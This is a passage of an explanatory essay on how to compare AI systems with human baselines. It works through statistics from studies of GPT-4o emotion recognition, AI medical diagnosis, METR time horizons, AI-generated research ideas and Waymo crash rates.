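| Pooled human answers | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Pooled GPT-4o answers | 95.9% | 92.4% |
| Pooled answers, people and GPT-4o mixed | 99.9% | 97.1% |

GPT-4o easily beat the average person, but the best people beat its best run on both tests. These figures, from Akben and colleagues' own study, contradict their claim that GPT-4o's accuracy surpasses that of any individual. On the original test, about 3 percent of participants, or more than 500 people, scored at least 91 percent, which is above GPT-4o's average. GPT-4o's exact rank is uncertain because the study reports an average of 90 percent in one place and a median of 86 percent in another, along with a range of scores that doesn't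 match. A score of 90 percent would put GPT-4o at about the 96th percentile of people, and 86 percent would put it at about the 90th.

To get the pooled scores, Akben and colleagues drew random groups of between 5 and 90 people, or of GPT-4o's runs, and took each group's most popular answer. As with the doctors who pooled their diagnoses, pooling improved people's scores because they made different mistakes. Suppose that 40 percent of people choose the right word for a photograph and 20 percent choose each of the three wrong ones. The typical person gets it wrong, but a large group will nearly always get it right. GPT-4o tended to make the same mistake every time. If it picks the same wrong word in nine runs out of ten, adding more runs makes the group even more likely to choose that word. Akben and colleagues compare this to asking one person repeatedly instead of polling a crowd. A fairer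 group comparison might pool several different AI models, whose mistakes could differ.

The crowd's near-perfect score is somewhat suspect because nobody can check what the people in the photographs felt. If the test's makers relied on majority opinion to choose the photographs or the answers, they built much of the crowd's success into the test. This affects the comparison between GPT-4o and single individuals less, since each answered alone and was scored against the same key.

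### How many people, and how many questions?

A human baseline needs to include the number of people, the spread of their scores, and a confidence interval for the difference between their average and the machine's score. Suppose 20 people take a test and average 71 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 points, the same as on the original emotion test. A machine scores 78 percent. The standard error of the human average is 14/√20, or 3.1 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the machine's 7-point lead runs from about 0.4 to 13.6 points, assuming the machine's score is exact. With 10 people, the interval would run from −3 to 17 points, so the average person might outscore the machine. Estimating the human average to within 3 points would take about 84 people.

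Researchers sometimes get a narrower interval by counting answers instead of people. If each of the 20 people answered 36 questions, treating the 720 answers as independent would shrink the interval to between 3.7 and 10.3 points. That interval is too narrow because one person's answers are related, since someone who reads faces badly will get many of the photographs wrong.

The spread in people's scores also means that a machine can beat the average human and still do worse than many people. A score of 78 is half a standard deviation above the average, so if people's scores follow a bell curve, the machine outperforms about 69 percent of them. The other 31 percent do better than the machine, and an employer might be able to hire from among them.

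A test's questions are a sample, just as its participants are. The 19-point gap between GPT-4o and the average person on the original emotion test has a confidence interval of only about 18.4 to 19.6 points because so many people took part, but that interval applies only to the test's 36 photographs. Other faces might be easier or harder for GPT-4o. If the gap varied from one photograph to the next with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), the interval for faces in general would run from about 11 to 27 points. Narrowing that interval would require more photographs rather than another 17,000 participants.

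## Under what conditions should those people work?

A large and well-chosen group of people can still score badly because of how researchers test them. Psychologists have long dealt with this problem by separating what people know from what they do, the distinction between competence and performance that Firestone borrowed. Babies, for example, expect objects to fall. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. But babies also have poor hand control and drop their favourite toys without seeming to care, so anyone who judged them by how they handle toys might conclude that they know nothing about gravity.

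Firestone uses the distinction mainly to interpret machines' failures. Some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles or other familiar objects, which no person would do unprompted. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Some differences remain after this kind of adjustment. Nine networks that other researchers trained on simple drawings easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone takes that as a sign of a real gap in ability.

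People's low scores need the same scrutiny as an AI's. A person who has the ability being tested can still score low because of an unfamiliar interface, a short deadline or a missing reference book.

### Equal conditions and customary conditions

Researchers can test people and machines under equal conditions, with the same instructions, tools and time, or under customary conditions, in which each side works as it normally does. Suppose accountants answer 60 percent of a set of tax questions correctly from memory and 90 percent with their usual reference books, while a machine answers 80 percent without books. If neither side has books, the machine wins by 20 points, which shows that it can recall more tax law. If the accountants have their books, they win by 10 points. That result is more useful to a client choosing between the two, but it doesn't show how much of the accountants' score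 comes from their skill and how much from the books.

Burnell and colleagues recommend equal conditions for measuring cognitive abilities. In their example, if a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, its score no longer measures memory.

Identical rules can still affect the two sides differently. A ban on reference books handicaps an accountant more than it does a language model that was trained on many such books. Equal time limits can also favour either side. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents do much better on long tasks, but the example still shows that which side does better can depend on how much time both are given.

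### Diagnosis without a search engine

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested physicians and AI systems under nearly equal conditions in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the Microsoft study in which 21 physicians averaged 20 percent on published diagnostic puzzles. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the treatment would be largely the same.

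| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has a model such as o3 play a panel of five doctors with different duties, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The best physician scored 41 percent. The AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only the 56 most recent ones. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set, so this mismatch doesn't explain their lead.

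Nori and colleagues wanted to measure what physicians could do by themselves. The physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. The original cases are online, so a physician could have looked up the answer, and some search engines now display AI-generated summaries that might give hints. The AI models faced a comparable barrier, since most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The comparison is therefore a reasonably fair test of unaided diagnosis.

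Microsoft's evaluation is a poor test of how physicians normally work. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that real physicians can search for information, read guidelines, consult colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to send the patient to an oncologist, who makes the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Margondai and colleagues add that Microsoft was evaluating its own product.

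The physicians also worked fast, averaging 11.8 minutes per case. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one.

The 60-point gap is far too large to be luck, and is good evidence that these AI systems solve rare, difficult cases much better than generalists working from memory. But it doesn't justify saying that AI is four times as accurate as doctors. To test physicians under their usual working conditions, researchers could give them a search tool that blocks the published cases and any discussion of them, turn off its AI summaries, and let the physicians consult a specialist. The test would also have to include everyday cases, which are most of what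 a generalist sees.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

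METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model will complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is then only a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data that found about the same ratio.

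METR's estimate of an AI's time horizon depends on how long people take to do the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. However, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, people working on the RE-Bench tasks were allowed to use language models. That probably made them faster, which would make both the tasks and the AI's time horizon look shorter.

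For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and ignores the failures. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is √(1 × 4), or two hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours to finish, the mean for all three is at least about 3.2 hours. Leaving out failures therefore makes hard tasks look too short, which understates what the AI can do.

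ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Differences between workers matter more, because the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates were all too high or too low by about as much as individual workers differ from one another.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the people METR hires have never seen the project before, while most professionals work on code they already know. In the original study, hired workers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as its maintainers did. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. That makes the horizon a sensible baseline for a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but it overstates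 the AI's relative performance if the alternative is an employee who has worked on the code for years.

The longest tasks had the weakest human data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, 31 of the 228 tasks were supposed to take people at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. The rest were estimates. The update also changed the set of tasks and the testing software, and the horizon of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, rose from 138 to 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

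METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that in November the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on these tasks too, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take them 1.5 to 5.4 hours. Nobody has shown that the same ratio applies, and it may be smaller for tasks that need little knowledge of an existing project.

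An error like this matters much less for the trend. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long, but the time it takes the horizon to double stays the same. This is why ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would affect the trend more. For example, METR might have assigned its strongest workers to the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

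Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

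METR also compares models with people directly. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

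### Scoring promise or results

Researchers also have to decide when to score the work. *TASTE*, the test of judgment about AI safety proposals, relied on experts' opinions of research that nobody had yet carried out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how reliable such opinions are. It started with ideas for research on language models that experts had rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have long since surpassed, had generated the others.

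Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 ideas to 43 researchers, who did not know whether each idea came from a person or an AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

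| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before anyone carried out the idea | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, afterwards | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, before | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, afterwards | 4.78 | 4.13 |

The AI ideas scored higher on promise and the human ideas scored higher on results, but the human lead is less certain than the AI lead because it depends on whether Si and colleagues count reviews or ideas. The 43 projects received 181 reviews. When the researchers treated each review as separate evidence, the human ideas' overall lead had a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a lead at least this large would occur by luck about 1% of the time if the two kinds of idea were equally good. When they averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 43 averages, the p-value was 0.175, which is too high to rule out luck.

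The test on reviews was also one-sided, checking only for a human lead, while the test on ideas was two-sided. Making the first test two-sided would raise its p-value only to about 0.02, so most of the disagreement comes from whether the test used reviews or ideas.

Counting ideas is the better choice for a claim about human and AI ideas in general. Four reviewers who read the same bad paper will probably all give it a low score, but they have still seen only one idea. If reviews of the same project have a correlation of *r*, and each project has *m* reviews, then *n* reviews are worth about

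*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 181 reviews, about 4.2 per project, and an invented correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 92. If the reviewers of each project agreed perfectly, the 181 reviews would be worth only 43.

The change in scores is clearer than the final ranking, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas. The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.63, a difference with a p-value of 0.004 even when Si and colleagues count only the 43 ideas. This is good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't settle whether the human ideas were better in the end. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, which is a reason for caution about any test that uses opinions of unexecuted proposals as its ground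 truth.

Working conditions differed slightly between the two groups. Researchers given human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, while those given AI ideas spent 94. The extra work could have made the human ideas look better. But the people with AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality. Si and colleagues regard these differences as normal for a small sample.

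### Motivation, practice and fatigue

People do worse when they have little reason to try. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its workers' success rates because they had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues for using those rates anyway, and calculates the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the workers. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. It's fair to account for people failing at long tasks too, but if many workers stopped because the pay wasn't worth another day's work, the faster trend partly reflects how long they were willing to keep going.

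Researchers should record how much they paid, whether the pay depended on hours or on success, how long each person worked, and who gave up and why. Si and colleagues report most of this. They paid $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and let people keep the projects and develop them into their own papers. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One had an idea that was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons. If many people had quit because their ideas weren't working, the finished projects would have made the ideas look better than they were.

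Researchers can test directly whether motivation affects scores by offering a randomly chosen half of the participants a large bonus for correct answers. If that half averages 75 percent and the other half averages 65, the lower score underestimates what people can do. It could still be the right baseline for a job that offers no such bonus.

Practice can favour either side. Microsoft's researchers could refine their system on 248 cases before testing it on the 56 that the physicians saw. The physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were correct, so they had little chance to discover how exact an answer had to be. METR also uses a small set of practice tasks to adjust the software around each model before the real test. A fair report would state how many practice tasks each side had, what feedback came with them, and whether the people had used the testing software before.

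Fatigue is easy to overlook when researchers report only an average. The physicians in Microsoft's study completed about 36 cases each, which at 11.8 minutes per case is roughly seven hours. The researchers gave each physician the cases in a random order so that no case would look harder just because everyone reached it last, but tired physicians would still lower the average. Researchers can check for fatigue by recording when people answer each case and when they take breaks, then comparing early scores with late ones.

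Fatigue may have lowered participants' scores even if they did as well at the end of a session as at the start, because practice may have raised the later scores by the same amount. To check, researchers could have a randomly chosen half of the participants stop midway and finish the next morning. Both groups would have had the same practice, so if the rested group did better on the remaining tasks, fatigue would be the likely reason.

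## How are driverless cars compared with human drivers?

Driverless cars are usually compared with an observed baseline, the crash rate in records that cover all human drivers, including tired, drunk and distracted ones. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, because its American competitors don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver.

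### From crashes to a crash rate

Driverless cars and human drivers can be compared by how many crashes of a chosen severity they have per mile. On its safety data page, Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo's figure for comparable human drivers is 3.77 per million miles, so its rate is 82 percent lower.

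A fair comparison counts the same thing for human drivers and driverless cars. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human baseline as 2.1 crashes per million miles, which would make a fleet look about 1.6 times as bad as it should.

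The human rate must also come from similar driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) matches vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet with a rate of 3 would be worse than Phoenix drivers and better than San Francisco drivers. Within each city, Waymo weights the human rate toward the areas where its cars drive most. It can't match the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the human baseline is too low.

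### Crashes that nobody reports

People often don't report crashes, for instance to avoid higher insurance premiums. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Driverless car companies, by contrast, have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. Until the rules changed in 2025, they had to report even a car scraping its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot.

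Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes by raising the human rate. If 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain only 68 percent of them, so dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the true rate. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77. Waymo's rate is 82 percent lower than the human rate with the correction and 74 percent lower without it. The correction is a national estimate, though, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

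Researchers can also compare crashes that are less likely to go unreported. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle is 82 percent below the human rate, without any correction for unreported crashes. This is good evidence that the correction does not account for most of the difference in injuries.

Comparisons of minor crashes depend much more on the correction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS article, kept the human figures unchanged and removed minor incidents from the driverless ones. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo cars without a driver accounted for 372 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. The human rate was 4.06, so a simple comparison would have made Waymo's rate look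 83 percent higher. The researchers judged that only 64 of the 372 were worth reporting, which reduced Waymo's rate to 1.28, 68 percent lower than the human rate.

The 68 percent reduction therefore depends on the researchers' judgment. They classed 39 of the 64 crashes as "maybe", and leaving those out would raise the reduction to 88 percent. But according to the federal data, police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes the researchers had judged not worth reporting, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 68 percent of the definite ones. If those shares also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, and the reduction would be about 59 percent. Waymo's cars still do better than human drivers under each of these choices.

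### Can outsiders trust Waymo's figures?

Waymo sells rides and wants permission to sell more, so it has an interest in how its cars compare with human drivers. It also decides which outcomes to feature and how to adjust the human crash rate. But it publishes mileage for each area and identifies the federal reports it used, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The IIHS, which car insurers fund, provides the best outside check. Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. However, they counted only 14 Waymo crashes with known injuries, and another 7 had unknown but nonfatal outcomes. If all 7 had caused injuries, the reduction would have been about 72 percent.

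The two analyses agree on the percentage but not on the underlying rates. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues also used a much larger area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo would still have 55 percent fewer injury crashes per mile under a deliberately harsh test that compared its cars' rate of 0.67, which includes injuries that nobody would have reported to police, with Teoh and colleagues' uncorrected human rate of 1.49 for all four cities.

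However, the outside researchers relied on the company for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that such descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read crash descriptions from all the driverless car companies. In 26 crashes, separate data on where the vehicles were damaged showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the companies' framing. People who read the same kind of text may also be misled, though perhaps less easily.

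Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This fits Waymo's count of 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes instead of 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front, so in many of the remaining rear-end crashes another vehicle probably hit the robotaxi.

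The injury figures are harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. In Jang's data, 28 percent of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44 percent of those in which the car had passengers. If all of Waymo's crashes had involved occupied cars, and injuries had risen in the same proportion, its injury rate would be about 1.05 and the reduction about 72 percent.

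Whether to make that adjustment depends on the purpose of the comparison. A passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied car. A city may reasonably count an empty car as a benefit, since it has no occupants to injure, but it should also count the extra traffic. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every passenger mile, and each passenger mile replaces one mile of ordinary driving, the city would have 1.34 injury crashes for every 3.77 it had before, a 64 percent reduction.

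These crash rates cover only Waymo's cars and may not apply to other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues mention an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a car from Cruise, a former competitor, that dragged a pedestrian. The researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies publish little or no mileage data.

### Failures without a crash

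On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction zone closed to traffic, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and had already halted them in California once that year.

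The same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars could enter closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June recall for a similar problem, so the earlier fix had evidently not been enough.

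Waymo's cars have also driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company recalled its software in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the corrected software was fully in use. Waymo reported no collisions.

These failures barely affect the 82 percent figure, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, and the comparison leaves out freeways anyway. But entering a closed lane is dangerous even when nobody is hurt. If each intrusion had a 1 in 200 chance of injuring a worker (an invented figure), ten intrusions would have a 95 percent chance of injuring nobody.

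A human baseline for such failures would have to count opportunities to fail instead of miles driven. For school buses, researchers could record every vehicle that approached a stopped bus and calculate what share of robotaxis and of human drivers failed to stop. People pass stopped buses too, and neither the incidents alone nor a low injury rate shows whether Waymo's cars do it more or less often than people.

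### Many injuries, few deaths

The strength of the evidence from this mileage depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges in this table account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,023 | About 182 | 82% (79–85%) |
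| Crashes with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Deaths | About 3 | No separate figure | Too few to estimate |

Waymo counts a serious crash only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, so its count may be too low. Even with ten more serious crashes, the reduction would still be 78 percent.

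Human driving in the United States causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. If the expected number is *μ*, the chance of exactly *k* deaths is

chance of *k* deaths = *e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* / *k*!

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 16 percent chance of causing one death or none. A fleet that was 82 percent safer would cause 0.6 deaths on average and have a 33 percent chance of causing exactly one. A single death would therefore be weak evidence about which kind of fleet caused it.

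More driving would help, but how much is needed depends on how safe the cars are. If robotaxis caused 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, about 800 million miles would probably be enough to show a statistically significant difference. If they caused only 20 percent fewer, it would take roughly 15 billion miles.

The figure of 1.2 includes freeways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out. In Teoh and colleagues' data, which cover only urban areas and exclude freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's distance would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes. One or none would then be much stronger evidence, because it would happen by luck only about 2 percent of the time. But this rate counts vehicles rather than deaths, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts twice. Waymo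 says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths.

Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids crashes that people cause, but weak evidence about deaths that only a machine would cause, because reconstructions of human crashes include none.

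### The attentive driver

An average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people actually drive and how well a human could drive, and consider both legitimate baselines. For the second, Waymo uses a driver it calls NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), who is sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. This baseline is idealized, since nobody drives like that all the time.

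A model of an attentive driver can be used to judge a car's performance in a single situation. Suppose a child steps into the road 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the car can slow by 7 metres per second every second. A driver who takes one second to react will hit the child at about 17 miles per hour. A driver who glances at a phone and takes two seconds will hit the child at 30 miles per hour, before starting to brake. A machine that reacts in half a second will stop about two metres short. The comparison depends on the reaction times, which are invented here, so a company that builds its own model of the attentive driver partly sets the standard for its own car.

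It is much harder to turn this driver into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in such a state. A rough calculation can still show what would have to be true. If people are impaired or distracted for a share *d* of their miles, and have *k* times the usual number of crashes during them, then

average rate = attentive rate × (1 − *d* + *dk*)

Suppose people are impaired or distracted for 10 percent of the miles they drive, and those miles are 6 times as dangerous as attentive ones. Attentive drivers would then have 2.51 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers overall. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 73 percent lower. For attentive drivers to match Waymo, the impaired or distracted miles would have to be about 47 times as dangerous as attentive ones, or about 16 times if they made up 30 percent of driving. Waymo's cars therefore probably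 have fewer injury crashes per mile than attentive drivers do, although this relies on Waymo's own human baseline.

Some baselines are stricter than the average driver but still describe real drivers. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber, the relevant comparison is with ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made that comparison in San Francisco and found that Waymo had a lower crash rate, but Waymo had driven only about a million miles in the trial.

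### Should robotaxis have to match a careful driver?

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The wording resembles the British offence of careless driving, which means driving less well than a competent and careful driver would.

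This driver differs slightly from Waymo's. An attentive driver passing a school at 30 miles per hour may see the child at once and still be unable to stop, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down. At 20 miles per hour, with the same one-second reaction time, the car would stop in under 15 metres, well short of the child.

One argument for the higher standard is that many passengers would otherwise have travelled with a sober, attentive driver. In the invented example, a robotaxi that only matched the average would have 50 percent more injury crashes than that driver. Human drivers can't use average behaviour as a legal excuse either. A motorist who hits a cyclist while texting isn't excused because many others text. A standard based on careful driving also covers conduct that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

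The main argument against requiring driverless cars to match attentive drivers is that waiting for better cars could lead to more deaths. Suppose a robotaxi has about 3.02 injury crashes per million miles, 20 percent fewer than the average driver. The attentive driver has 2.51, so the higher standard would keep the robotaxi off the road. If it would have replaced 100 million miles of average driving a year, each year of delay would mean about 75 more injury crashes, but if it would have replaced only attentive driving, each year of delay would prevent about 50. The case for waiting therefore depends on whose driving the robotaxis would replace, and a less strict standard may be justified for a service that mainly takes people home from bars than for one that replaces sober commuters.

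Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting" the record of human drivers. That is a good objection to demanding perfection, but not to comparing the cars with a careful and competent driver, who will still sometimes crash.

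A more serious objection to the careful-driver standard is that regulators can't easily measure it. They can calculate the average driver's crash rate from police records, but they would need experts or a model to judge what a careful driver would have done in each case, and these may disagree. This is a reason to use both baselines, with average crash rates showing whether robotaxis reduce injuries in a city and the careful-driver standard applied to particular manoeuvres. On present evidence, Waymo's cars would probably meet the careful-driver standard for injury crashes, but not when they drive past a stopped school bus.

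## What should a decision to deploy AI be compared with?

Waymo's cars already carry passengers, so regulators can compare crash rates on real roads, but most organizations have little more than test scores when they decide whether to deploy an AI system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that testing AI by itself measures something different from testing people working with it. They would keep the cheap standalone tests for early screening and add tests with real participants once a system is close to deployment.

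An organization usually has up to four options: keep its current process, use AI alone, give AI to its staff, or offer no service, which is what many people have now. The right baseline depends on what the AI would change.

| Proposed use | What happens now | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a specialist | Specialists work with their usual checks and colleagues | AI alone against that whole process |
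| Assisting a specialist | The specialist works without AI | The specialist with AI against the specialist without it, and against AI alone |
| Serving people who see nobody | They search the web, ask family or wait | People given the AI against similar people left to their usual methods |

### Three different jobs

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and may refer it to a conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Beating one radiologist is therefore not the same as beating this process. But the process detects only about 70 percent of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

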